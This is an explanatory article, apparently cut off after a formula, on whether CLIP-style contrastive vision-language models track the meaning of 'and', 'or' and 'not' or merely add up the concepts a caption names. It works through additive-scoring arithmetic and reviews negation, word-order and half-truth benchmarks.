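# Do vision-language models understand "and", "or" and "not", or do they add up concepts?

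## How a contrastive model scores a caption, and what "and", "or" and "not" require

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. Contrastive models, one widely used family, take an image and a caption and return a single score for how well the two match. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP's scores depend heavily on the objects in a caption, but it is much less clear how much they depend on the words that join those objects, even though these words affect whether the caption is true. For example, "a dog and a bicycle", "a dog or a bicycle" and "a dog but no bicycle" name the same two objects but are true of different sets of photographs.

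CLIP may represent what "and", "or" and "not" mean, or it may roughly add up the concepts in the caption, regardless of how those words connect them. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because a score that only adds concepts will often still rank the right image first.

### From an image and a caption to one number

CLIP consists of two separate networks. The image encoder takes in pixels, the text encoder takes in the words of the caption, and each ends in a linear map that brings its output to a common length (512 numbers in the small model ViT-B/32, 768 in the larger ViT-L/14). The model then divides each list of numbers by its own length as a vector, so that only a direction is left. That unit vector is the embedding. Writing $v_I$ for the embedding of image $I$ and $t_c$ for the embedding of caption $c$, the score is

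$$s(I,c) = v_I \cdot t_c = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Even correct captions have cosines far below 1. *Logic Unseen* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows four photographs with correct captions, and ViT-L/14 gives these pairs cosines between 0.22 and 0.29. Replacing one object in each caption with a wrong one lowers the cosine by 0.04 to 0.06. The highest-scoring wrong caption, at 0.25, still scores above the correct captions of two other photographs. A cosine therefore means little by itself, and every test of these models compares one score with another.

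The text encoder processes "a dog but no bicycle" without access to any image, and the image encoder processes the photograph without access to the caption. The model combines their outputs only in the final dot product, so "but no" can affect the score only by changing the direction of the caption's vector.

This separation also makes the design useful. A search engine can embed a million photographs once, store the vectors, and answer each new query with one pass through the text encoder and a million dot products, which take little compute. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with LLaVA, a generative vision-language model that processes an image and a text together and answers in words. To search a collection this way, LLaVA would need all the images in its context window at once, which is impractical. *When Negation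 Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP models as a common building block of search and recommendation systems.

Another use is zero-shot classification, sorting images into classes without training on examples of those classes. The user writes a caption such as "A photo of a dog." for each class and picks the class whose caption scores highest. CLIP's encoders are also used in larger systems, and *SpaceVLM* (2025) lists text-to-image generators and multimodal language models among them. LLaVA, for example, passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model.

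### The contrastive loss

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. For a batch of $N$ pairs the model computes all $N^2$ cosines $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$. The true pairs are those with $i=j$. Training then lowers the quantity

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

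The left-hand fraction holds image $i$ fixed and compares its own caption with all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction holds caption $i$ fixed and compares its own image with all the images, so the loss is symmetric. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the model learns along with its other parameters. A smaller $\tau$ magnifies differences in cosine. The loss is low when every true pair scores well above the other entries in its row and column.

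This formula does not account for whether a caption is true of an image. A caption counts as wrong for an image if it came with a different one, even if it describes both. Some later models change the formula. SigLIP, for example, replaces the softmax (the fractions above) with a sigmoid loss, which treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. At test time, it still scores a caption by comparing one image vector with one text vector.

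### What the connectives require

In logic, a truth table defines a connective by showing whether the whole sentence is true for each combination of true and false parts. "But" has the same truth table as "and", though it also suggests a contrast.

| A | B | A and B | A or B | not B | A but not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | true | true | true |
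| false | true | false | true | false | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | false |

The top-row entry for "or" depends on whether the word is read inclusively or exclusively. In classical logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "or" is inclusive: a disjunction is true if at least one of its parts is true, so it stays true when both are. English speakers also use "or" exclusively, to mean one or the other but not both, and benchmark builders do not all choose the same reading. Zhou and colleagues, whose benchmark LogicBench covers nine kinds of logical relation, define disjunction as the selection of one option from several. For the medical part of LogicBench, they asked language models to produce wrong answers by joining one correct and one incorrect clause with "or", but such a sentence is true on both readings.

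A truth table yields true or false, whereas CLIP yields a cosine, so something has to connect the two. Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, counts a simple description as true of an image when the model scores it above its own negation, and then derives the truth of compound descriptions by the usual rules. (Brody goes on to prove that a cosine score cannot meet a strict set of requirements built on this idea.) Most tests use something weaker, which is that true should outscore false. This can mean two things:

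- For a fixed caption, each image of which the caption is true should score higher than each image of which it is false.
- For a fixed image, each caption that is true of it should score higher than each caption that is false of it.

A model can satisfy the condition on images and fail the condition on captions. Additive scoring shows how.

### Additive scoring

Let $K(c)$ be the set of concepts that caption $c$ names, and let $m(I,k)$ be the match between image $I$ and concept $k$ taken alone, for instance the cosine between the photograph and "a dog". Additive scoring is the hypothesis that

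$$s(I,c) \approx \frac{1}{Z_c}\sum_{k\in K(c)} m(I,k),$$

where $Z_c$ is a positive number that depends on which concepts the caption names, but not on the image and not on the connective.

The formula follows if the text encoder gives a caption an embedding that points in the same direction as the sum of its concepts' embeddings $u_k$. Normalising that sum means dividing it by its length, $Z_c = \lVert\sum_k u_k\rVert$. The dot product of $v_I$ with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the score is $\sum_k v_I\cdot u_k$ divided by $Z_c$. Whether real caption embeddings come close to such sums is an empirical question with its own body of evidence.

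The additive hypothesis is stronger than the common description of CLIP as a bag of words. A bag of words records which words occur but not their order. It could distinguish "a dog and a bicycle" from "a dog but no bicycle", because only the second contains "no". It would confuse the second with "a bicycle but no dog", because the two contain the same words. Under additive scoring, all three captions get the same score.

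### Four photographs and three captions

The table below compares four photographs: one of a dog and a bicycle, one of a dog alone, one of a bicycle alone, and one of an empty street. A photograph gets one point for each of the caption's concepts that appears in it. All three captions name the same two concepts, so $Z_c$ is the same for all of them and can be left out. Each cell gives the additive score, then whether the caption is true of the photograph.

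| Photograph | "a dog and a bicycle" | "a dog or a bicycle" | "a dog but no bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and bicycle | 2, true | 2, true | 2, false |
| dog only | 1, false | 1, true | 1, true |
| bicycle only | 1, false | 1, true | 1, false |
| neither | 0, false | 0, false | 0, false |

Each column compares the photographs for one caption. The ranking is right for "and", where the only photograph that fits scores highest, and for "or", where all three photographs that fit score above the one that does not. It is wrong for "a dog but no bicycle", because the photograph with both a dog and a bicycle scores highest, and the only correct photograph ties with the one of a bicycle alone.

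The reason "and" and "or" come out right is that both rise with the number of concepts present. They differ only in where the line between true and false falls, at two points for "and" and at one point for "or", and a ranking contains no such line. "But not" is another matter, because the bicycle would have to lower the score and in the sum it raises it. (An exclusive "or" would fail too, with a false photograph in first place.)

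Each row compares captions for a fixed image, and additive scoring gives them all the same score. The photograph of the dog alone gets one point from each caption, though the "and" caption is false of it and the other two are true. So a search system's excellent results for "a dog and a bicycle" are no evidence that its scores depend on the word "and". Testing this requires holding the image fixed and changing the connective.

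Testing whether a model distinguishes "and" from inclusive "or" also requires an image with exactly one of the two objects, since the two captions differ in truth only there. In one of their four examples, Zhou and colleagues change "and" to "or" in the caption of a photograph of a man holding a spatula and a pan. The cosine rises from 0.290 to 0.294, while replacing the spatula with a book lowers it to 0.249. They present the small change as a logical failure. Additive scoring does predict a small change, but on the inclusive reading the "or" caption is true of a man who holds both things, so a model that handled "or" perfectly need not score it lower.

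The table shows the best case for additive scoring because it uses whole points. Real matches are graded, so a large, clear dog with no bicycle might get a higher total score than a small dog beside a half-hidden bicycle. Additive scoring can then rank images wrongly even for "and".

### Retrieval, multiple choice and chance

Benchmarks for connectives have two main formats, which correspond to the columns and the rows of the table. In retrieval, the caption is fixed and the model ranks a collection of images. The usual measure is recall@k, the share of captions for which a correct image is among the k highest-scored. If one of the $N$ images is labelled correct, random ranking gives a recall@k of $k/N$.

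Alhamoud and colleagues use both formats in NegBench, their negation benchmark. For its retrieval task, they take captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and add a statement that some object is absent. The collection has 5,000 images, so chance for recall@5 is 0.1%. Almost any working model scores far above that, so beating chance is very little evidence that a model understands negation. One sample caption mentions a table, pies, a person and a wall hung with pots and pans, then adds that there is no fork. An additive scorer can find this photograph from the things that are present, and "fork" adds one misleading point to the score of any other image that contains one. Sammani and colleagues also point out that several photographs may satisfy the same negated caption, although the benchmark labels only one as correct.

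To make the negated object matter more, Alhamoud and colleagues also generated pairs of synthetic images that differ by one object, such as an armadillo with and without a cactus. The top two rows of the table show this comparison.

In a multiple-choice test, the model scores several captions for one image, and the highest-scoring caption is its answer. NegBench offers four captions, so chance accuracy is 25%. A language model rephrases captions built from three templates: "This image includes A", "This image does not include B", and "This image includes A but not B". Most parts of LogicBench also have four options, but its medical part has five, so chance there is 20%. Researchers still use the NegBench tasks, and *HANCLIP* (2026) reports results on both.

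An additive scorer does not guess at random, so its accuracy need not be close to chance, which is 25% here. It gives a caption one point for each object it names that is in the photograph, even if the caption denies that object. One NegBench photograph contains a person and no fork, and the correct option is "A person is present in this image, but there's no fork." The wrong options describe a fork with no person, a fork, and no person. "Person" earns one point and "fork" earns none, so the correct option ties with two false ones and the additive scorer is right a third of the time. In another question, the photograph has a motorbike and no person, and the correct option is "There is no person in this image." That caption names only an absent thing, so it gets zero points, while two false options that deny the motorbike get one each. The additive scorer is always wrong on this question.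 We should therefore expect accuracy well below 25% on questions of this kind if denied objects count as present, and such a result is not just noise.

Some tests narrow the choice to two captions, with chance at 50%. In the half-truth test of Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, one caption is short and correct and the other is the same caption with one plausible but false detail added. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct caption scores higher:

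$$\mathrm{Acc} = \Pr\left[s(I,A) > s(I,A^-)\right],$$

with $A$ for the short caption and $A^-$ for the half-truth.

These captions name different numbers of concepts, so $Z_c$ matters again. Suppose the photograph shows only a dog, with match $a$ for "dog" and $b$ for "bicycle", and let $\rho$ be the cosine between the embeddings of the two concepts. "A dog" scores $a$. "A dog and a bicycle" scores $(a+b)/\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, which is larger whenever

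$$b > \left(\sqrt{2+2\rho}-1\right)a.$$

For $\rho=0$, adding the absent bicycle raises the score if its match to the image is more than about 0.41 times the dog's. For $\rho=0.5$, the threshold is about 0.73 times. The narrow range of cosines in the examples from Zhou and colleagues suggests that absent objects do not score zero in practice, so they may well exceed these thresholds. Under additive scoring, a false addition can therefore raise the score, and it is more likely to do so when the detail is plausible in the scene.

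A test can also compare images and captions at once. Each item in *Winoground* (2022), a test of sensitivity to word order, has two images and two captions. The text score requires the right caption for each image, the image score requires the right image for each caption, and the group score requires both. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the chance levels as 1/4, 1/4 and 1/6. The group chance level is 1/6 because the two true pairs must have the two highest of the four scores, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders.

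The same design would work for connectives. An item could use the captions "a dog but no bicycle" and "a bicycle but no dog" with the photographs of the dog alone and the bicycle alone. Additive scoring gives each of the four caption-photograph pairs one point, so an additive model fails the item on all three measures.

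## Are caption embeddings sums of concept embeddings?

Researchers often call CLIP a bag of words, and in doing so they conflate three claims: that a caption's embedding is close to a sum of embeddings for its parts (the assumption behind additive scoring), that word order does not affect the caption's embedding, and that function words such as "not" do not affect it. The table describes three imaginary text encoders that each satisfy exactly one of these claims.

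| Imaginary encoder | Sum of parts? | Ignores order? | Ignores "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one vector per noun phrase, with separate vectors for "red cube", "blue cube" and "no cube" | yes | no | no |
| Looks up an unrelated random vector for each collection of words | no | yes | no |
| Deletes "not" and "no", then looks up an unrelated random vector for each remaining sentence | no | no | yes |

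The encoder in the top row distinguishes "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere", because the two sums have different terms. Its vector for "no cube" could even point away from images of cubes. So an additive encoder can still capture logical structure, depending on what it adds. If the parts are single words, additivity implies that word order doesn't matter. If the parts are single-word concepts, added in the same way whatever connects them, all three claims hold.

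### Ideal words

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, gave additivity a precise form. They take captions that vary along several factors, such as a colour and an object. Let $z=(z_1,\dots,z_k)$ be one choice from each factor and $u_z$ the embedding of the resulting caption. The embeddings are linearly factored if, for every combination,

$$u_z = u_0 + u_{z_1} + \dots + u_{z_k}.$$

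All the captions share $u_0$. Every other vector belongs to one value of one factor, and the vectors of each factor sum to zero, which makes the decomposition unique. Trager and colleagues call these vectors "ideal words".

Computing them takes only averages. With the colours blue, red and green and the objects bike and house there are six captions. Then $u_0$ is the mean of the six embeddings, and

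$$u_{\text{green}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u_{\text{green bike}} + u_{\text{green house}}\right) - u_0.$$

Such averages give the linearly factored set with the smallest total squared distance from the real embeddings.

An ideal word is not the embedding of the word itself, and "green house" shows the difference. The text encoder processes the whole caption together, so "house" affects what "green" contributes. Averaging over several objects removes most of that effect. When Trager and colleagues gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the sum $u_0+u_{\text{green}}+u_{\text{house}}$ in place of the ordinary prompt, "green" simply meant the colour. (For this they used the text encoder's output before its final projection.)

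Why should a neural network produce sums at all? The contrastive loss treats scores as log-probabilities. Leaving out the temperature, the probability of caption $z$ given image $y$ is proportional to $e^{u_z\cdot v_y}$. If $u_z$ is a sum, this becomes a product with one term per factor:

$$p(z\mid y) \propto e^{u_{z_1}\cdot v_y}\times\dots\times e^{u_{z_k}\cdot v_y}.$$

The factors are then conditionally independent, meaning that for a given image, the choice of object does not affect the choice of colour. Conversely, Trager and colleagues prove that if the image embeddings span the whole space and the model's probabilities make the factors independent given any image, the caption embeddings are linearly factored. They also show that a weaker condition is enough for classification. If the most likely value of each factor does not depend on the other factors, the ideal words give the same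 answer as the original embeddings.

Independence is plausible for a photograph of one object. It fails for a photograph of a red cube and a blue sphere, where "red" fits a caption about the cube and not one about the sphere. In fact, if embeddings add colours to shapes, then every image satisfies

$$s(\text{red cube}) + s(\text{blue sphere}) = s(\text{blue cube}) + s(\text{red sphere}),$$

so the two correct descriptions can never both outscore the two wrong ones. This is the problem of attribute binding, representing which property belongs to which object.

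The main experiment used MIT-States and UT Zappos, two datasets that label each image with an attribute and an object. Trager and colleagues compared three sources of class vectors for CLIP ViT-L/14: the full caption for each attribute-object pair, separate captions for the attribute and the object ("real words"), and ideal words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Class vectors | MIT-States: pair | attribute | object | UT Zappos: pair | attribute | object |
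|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 7.7 | 16.2 | 47.8 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 55.7 |
| Real words | 10.0 | 19.3 | 49.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| Ideal words | 11.5 | 21.4 | 50.8 | 10.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

MIT-States has 115 attributes and 245 objects, so full captions require 28,175 vectors and ideal words require 360. The ideal words did better, so whatever the full captions contained beyond the sum did not help on this task. On UT Zappos, however, using the sum lowered accuracy on pairs from 12.4% to 10.8%.

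Ideal words also helped remove unwanted associations. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, averaging the hair-colour captions over gender cut the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing group from 14.9 points to 1.6. On Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, the gap fell from 39.1 points to 23.3, though an existing method reduced it to 15.7.

These results show that sums can replace caption embeddings well in some tasks. They don't show how close the two are, and the ideal words are averages of the embeddings of the same captions that their sums approximate. A stricter test would compute concept embeddings from some combinations and use them to predict the embeddings of others. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) combines a measure of linearity with a test of additive generalisation for this reason. The attribute-object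 captions also contain no "and", "or" or "not", so these results don't show how models handle those words.

### "Cat and flower"

*Seeing What's Not There* (Aggarwal, More and colleagues, 2026) tested the connective "and". It added CLIP's embeddings of "cat" and "flower" and found that the sum was close to CLIP's embedding of "cat and flower". An online summary of the paper gives the cosine similarity as 0.86.

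Even with a cosine of 0.86 to the sum, a unit-length caption embedding has a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.86^2}\approx 0.51$ at right angles to the sum. The embeddings of the single words may also be nearly as close to the caption embedding as their sum is. If $\rho$ is the cosine between "cat" and "flower", the average cosine of "cat and flower" with the two words is $0.86\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which is 0.82 for $\rho=0.8$.

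Subtraction has the same problem. Subtracting "flower" from "cat and flower" should leave "cat", but according to the online summary the result has a cosine of −0.33 with "cat". This may be because, in the ideal-words formula, every caption embedding contains the shared vector $u_0$, so adding two captions counts it twice and subtracting one from another removes it. Aggarwal and colleagues, who use subtraction to repair negated captions, add back an "anchor", the mean embedding of a few neutral words, and the cosine with "cat" rises to 0.83. A large shared component makes any two captions look similar, so a raw cosine overstates how well a sum captures a particular caption.

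The same caution applies to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which measures the cosine between the embedding of a two-word phrase and the sum of its words' embeddings. It reports a cosine of about 1.0 for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, and 0.79 for the language model BERT. The text encoders of vision-language models have cosines close to Word2Vec's.

Embeddings of whole objects add up in a similar way. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) uses artificial scenes and estimates the embedding of, say, "red cube" by averaging over scenes that contain one. In plots, the embedding of "red cube and blue sphere" lies near the sum of the embeddings of its two objects. The pattern is clearest for text and more distorted for CLIP's image embeddings. A sum of whole objects preserves which colour goes with which shape, so here the encoder resembles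 the one in the top row of the opening table.

Some text-only embedding models are also additive. In the models that *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) examines, the sum of the embeddings of "red" and "ball" is almost as similar to the embedding of "red ball" as the embedding of the paraphrase "red-colored ball" is.

But a caption's own embedding can work better for retrieval than the sum of its concept embeddings. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) encodes each object in a scene separately, with phrases such as "large red rubber sphere", and averages the vectors into one query. This lowers Recall@10 from 23.0% with ordinary CLIP to 9.4%, although the single-object vectors work very well on their own.

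### Word order: the ARO benchmark

The description of CLIP as a bag of words goes back to *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). The paper's benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), has more than 50,000 test cases. In each, the model scores several captions for one image.

Two of its four tasks swap words. The relation task contrasts "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse", and the attribute task contrasts "the crouched cat and the open door" with "the open cat and the crouched door". Yuksekgonul and colleagues built these from Visual Genome, a collection of images with labelled objects, attributes and relations. They kept only objects at least a quarter as wide and as high as the image, cropped the image to the two objects, and dropped symmetric relations such as "next to". This left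 23,937 relation cases and 28,748 attribute cases.

The remaining two tasks use captions from the COCO and Flickr30k collections. The model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions. One version shuffles only the nouns and adjectives, another shuffles all the other words, a third rearranges groups of three words, and the fourth shuffles the words within each group. The table shows accuracy in per cent for CLIP ViT-B/32 and three other vision-language models.

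| Task | Chance | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation swap | 50 | 59 | 59 | 73 | 24 |
| Attribute swap | 50 | 62 | 88 | 87 | 73 |
| COCO order | 20 | 46 | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| Flickr30k order | 20 | 60 | 37 | 47 | 13 |

(The paper's text also gives CLIP 63% on relations, but in its tables that is the score of a fine-tuned version.)

A model that ignored word order would give both captions in a swap the same score and end up at chance. CLIP's results on the swaps are not far above that. The relation score gives each relation equal weight, however rare it is. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up 15,482 of the 23,937 cases, and CLIP gets 49% on each, while some verbs have only ten or so examples. Weighting every case equally would bring CLIP's score closer to 50%.

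The shuffling tasks are harder to reconcile with a strict bag of words. CLIP picks the original caption more than twice as often as chance would predict, so its score depends on order, although a preference for fluent text could account for part of this. FLAVA picks the original only 4% of the time, which is stronger evidence of sensitivity to order. A model that ignored order would score close to chance, so FLAVA must systematically give the scrambled captions higher scores.

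Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested ordinary retrieval with the words of each caption in random order. CLIP's recall@1 for finding the right COCO image fell from 30.1% to 20.5%. That drop of about a third is more than "marginal", their description of such losses, but 20.5% is still about a thousand times the chance rate for 5,000 images. Most of what CLIP needs to find a photograph is in the words themselves, and a contrastive loss does little to make it learn anything else.

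So ARO supports the weaker claim that CLIP's match score makes little use of word order when two captions contain the same words. The caption vector may still contain the information that order conveys. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that a linear classifier can use CLIP's text embeddings to identify which attribute belongs to which object. A model with separate image and text encoders can also be more sensitive to word order. After Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions as wrong answers, it reached 81% on relations and 71% on attributes.

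Neither passing nor failing ARO shows whether a model responds correctly to "not", because swapping and shuffling leave every function word in the caption.

### Why sums are useful

Adding embeddings is a reasonable way to represent a graded form of "and". If scores are log-probabilities, adding them multiplies the probabilities, which gives the probability that both conditions hold if they are independent.

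Sums also help with zero-shot classification. Suppose that CLIP saw purple flowers and ordinary buses in training but never a purple bus. An encoder with an unrelated vector for every combination would have no useful vector for "a purple bus". An additive encoder can reuse what it learned about each part. This can greatly reduce the number of vectors needed, as when 360 ideal words replace 28,175 captions. A model that abandoned additivity to handle "not" would lose much of its usefulness, so it should depart from the sum only where a connective requires it.

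### How far a connective must move the embedding

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, measure such departures directly. They write the embedding of a caption about concepts $A$ and $B$ as

$$t = \alpha\, t_A + \omega\, t_B + t_\perp,$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the embeddings of "a A" and "a B", and the residual $t_\perp$ is at right angles to both. Over 3,081 pairs of COCO objects, $A$'s share of the weight, $\alpha/(\alpha+\omega)$, averages 0.52 for "and" captions and 0.59 for captions such as "a dog but not a bicycle". The bicycle therefore keeps about 41% of the weight in a caption that denies it, and the residual has to do the work of the negation.

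The required size of the residual depends on the comparison. Suppose one photograph is compared with the captions "a dog and a bicycle" and "a dog but no bicycle". If both captions give the concepts the same weights, the weighted sums cancel and only the residuals affect which caption scores higher. Even a tiny difference is enough, but it must favor the first caption when the photograph shows a bicycle and the second when it doesn't. A constant preference for one caption would be right for only one kind of photograph.

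Ranking photographs for a fixed caption is more demanding. Let $I$ show a dog alone and $J$ a dog with a bicycle, and suppose the two match "a dog" equally well. For "a dog but no bicycle", $I$ comes out ahead only if

$$v_I\cdot t_\perp - v_J\cdot t_\perp > \omega\,(v_J\cdot t_B - v_I\cdot t_B).$$

The noun "bicycle" raises the wrong photograph's score above the correct one's, and the residual must more than offset that difference. If the noun's weight is $\omega=0.5$ and the bicycle raises the photograph's match with "a bicycle" by 0.05, the residual must contribute more than $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$. In the caption "no bicycle", the noun's weight is closer to 1, so the residual must contribute closer to 0.05.

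These numbers are small compared with how far "not" moves a caption's embedding. Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many objects in CLIP ViT-B/32. The difference has an average length of 0.31, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 between the two captions, and it points in a similar direction for different objects. So "not" does change the encoder's output. Adding a vector of length 0.31 to a caption's embedding can change the gap between two images' scores by up to 0.31 times the distance between the images' embeddings. For images with a cosine of 0.7, that is up to 0.24, several times the change the example requires.

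However, most of the movement is in directions that do not separate images with the object from images without it. On average, the difference vector lowers the score by 0.017 for images that contain the object and raises it by 0.008 for images that do not. The combined shift of 0.025 favors images without the object, but it is too small to outweigh the effect of the noun, so images with the object still tend to rank first.

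More length alone would not solve this. Let $G$ be the residual's share of the variance in scores across images, when the variances of the residual and the weighted sum are added together. If the two parts are uncorrelated and their differences between images follow a normal distribution, Alshehri and colleagues show that the residual reverses the order of a random pair of images with probability

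$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{1-G}.$$

An uncorrelated residual reverses about 10% of pairs at $G=0.1$, 25% at $G=0.5$, and close to half as $G$ approaches 1, so it can shuffle a ranking but not reverse it. (In their data the correlation averages about 0.31 in absolute value, so the formula is approximate.) To rank images for "no bicycle" in the opposite order to "a bicycle", either the residual's score must fall where the noun's score rises, and by more, or the weight on the noun must be negative.

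## What happens with "and" and "or"

Adding a false detail to a true caption makes the caption false if the detail is joined with "and", but not if it is joined with "or". If a photograph shows a dog and no bicycle, "a dog and a bicycle" is false, so a scorer that follows the meaning of "and" should give it a lower score than "a dog". "A dog or a bicycle" is still true, whether "or" is inclusive or exclusive. An additive scorer gives the two longer captions the same score.

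For "and", there is a careful test of this. For "or", the evidence is much thinner.

### How the half-truth test works

Kargi and colleagues build their half-truth test from existing image captions. A language model picks out the noun phrases in a caption ("brown horse", "three dogs") and the relations between them ("person riding horse"). One noun phrase becomes the short correct caption, called the anchor. The language model then makes a small wrong edit, called a foil, to another part of the caption. Kargi and colleagues join the edited part to the anchor with "and" to make the half-truth. In one example, the photograph shows elephants near a log, the anchor is "log", and the half-truth is "log and zebras".

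The table shows the four kinds of error and the number of comparisons for each. The images come from COCO and from CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, supplied the foils.

| Error in the added part | Example | COCO, Qwen | COCO, Mistral | CC3M, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | "red car" becomes "red truck" | 195 | 177 | 173 |
| Wrong attribute | "red car" becomes "blue car" | 59 | 75 | 78 |
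| Wrong relation word | "on" becomes "under" | 167 | 159 | 157 |
| Swapped roles | "dog chasing cat" becomes "cat chasing dog" | 88 | 43 | 66 |
| Total | | 509 | 454 | 474 |

These 1,437 comparisons remained after three rounds of checking. The models that wrote the foils had no access to the images, so a foil could be true by accident. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, first compared each candidate with its image. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed the candidates and proposed replacements of the same kind. Finally, people inspected the candidates and kept only the additions they judged wrong for the image.

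Without such checks, foils that happen to be true are probably common. Kargi and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-30B to check 1,000 of the foils they generated for training, and it labeled 246 as true. This estimate is rough, because the model's labels for relations matched human labels only 55.8% of the time.

### CLIP usually scores the half-truth higher

On the 509 COCO comparisons with Qwen's foils, CLIP scores the anchor higher than the foil only 34.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sampling error is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. CLIP's accuracy is 40.2% when the added part is a noun phrase with a wrong object or attribute, and 27.8% when it is a wrong relation.

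Kargi and colleagues also tested models on a larger set of 25,606 comparisons, which they generated from 5,000 COCO images. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average change in cosine from adding the false part. SigLIP 2 is a newer version of SigLIP, and NegCLIP is the model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned with swapped captions.

| Model | Accuracy: noun phrase | relation | all | Change in cosine: noun phrase | relation |
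|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.9 | 32.9 | 40.6 | +0.002 | +0.017 |
| SigLIP | 56.9 | 38.8 | 45.7 | 0.000 | +0.018 |
| SigLIP 2 | 69.9 | 45.2 | 54.6 | −0.013 | +0.005 |
| NegCLIP | 69.8 | 48.3 | 56.5 | −0.011 | +0.003 |

CLIP's accuracy is lower on the checked comparisons, which suggests that accidentally true foils aren't the reason for its failures. However, the two sets contain different mixes of error types, so they aren't directly comparable.

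All four models do worse on relations than on noun phrases, and all four are below 50% on relations. Additive scoring offers a simple explanation. Suppose a photograph shows a person riding a horse, and the half-truth is "a horse and a person under a horse". The addition names a person, and there really is a person in the photograph. Only "under" is false, and an additive scorer has no way to hold that against the caption. With "log and zebras", by contrast, the added object is missing from the picture and contributes less to the score. (The relation additions are also longer and name the anchor twice, so the comparison between the two kinds is not perfectly clean.)

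### The arithmetic of a false detail

Under additive scoring, the half-truth's score is $(a+b)/\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, where $a$ is now the photograph's match with the anchor, $b$ is its match with the added part, and $\rho$ is the cosine between the two texts. The table uses illustrative values, with $a$ fixed at 0.25 while $b$ and $\rho$ vary.

| Match of the added part | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
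|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0.25$, as for an object that is present | 0.354 | 0.289 | 0.264 |
| $b=0.23$, as for a plausible absent object | 0.339 | 0.277 | 0.253 |
| $b=0.20$, as for an implausible absent object | 0.318 | 0.260 | 0.237 |

Only the bottom right cell is below 0.25. In every other cell, the addition raises the score, even though the added part never matches the photograph better than the anchor does.

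This happens because normalisation divides by the length of the summed embeddings. The less similar the two embeddings are, the shorter their sum and the smaller the divisor. If the two texts had identical embeddings ($\rho=1$), the formula would give the plain average of $a$ and $b$, so any addition with a weaker match would lower the score. At $\rho=0.8$, the score drops only if $b$ is below 0.224, and at $\rho=0$ only if $b$ is below 0.104. An additive model therefore penalises a false detail most readily when the detail's embedding is close to the anchor's.

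The column for $\rho=0.8$ is probably the most realistic, because caption embeddings share a large common component. In that column, a plausible absent object raises the score by 0.003 and an object that is present raises it by 0.014. CLIP's average changes in the larger set are 0.002 for noun phrases and 0.017 for relations. The close match in size is partly luck, since the inputs are invented. But the order doesn't depend on those inputs, because under the formula a better-matching addition always gives a higher score.

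The same arithmetic explains how CLIP can be sensitive to a wrong object in one test and not in another. In the examples from Zhou and colleagues, replacing a correct object with a wrong one lowered the cosine by 0.04 to 0.06. This kind of change replaces a good match in the sum with a weaker one, while adding a wrong object leaves the good match in place.

### The conjunction fallacy, and a control for length

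Kargi and colleagues compare their result with the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. The probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability that one of them is true, yet adding a plausible detail to a description often makes people judge it more likely. CLIP's scores behave similarly, except that the photograph shows the added detail is wrong.

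The comparison only goes so far, because a cosine is not a probability. By the rule of probability, even a *true* addition can't make a caption more likely. In a search engine, however, a true detail should raise the score, since it helps to single out the right image. Kargi and colleagues use this standard in a second measure, the Correct Ordering Rate. They add a true part to the anchor as well, which gives a caption $A^+$, and count how often all three captions come out in the right order:

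$$\mathrm{COR} = \Pr\left[s(I,A^+) > s(I,A) > s(I,A^-)\right].$$

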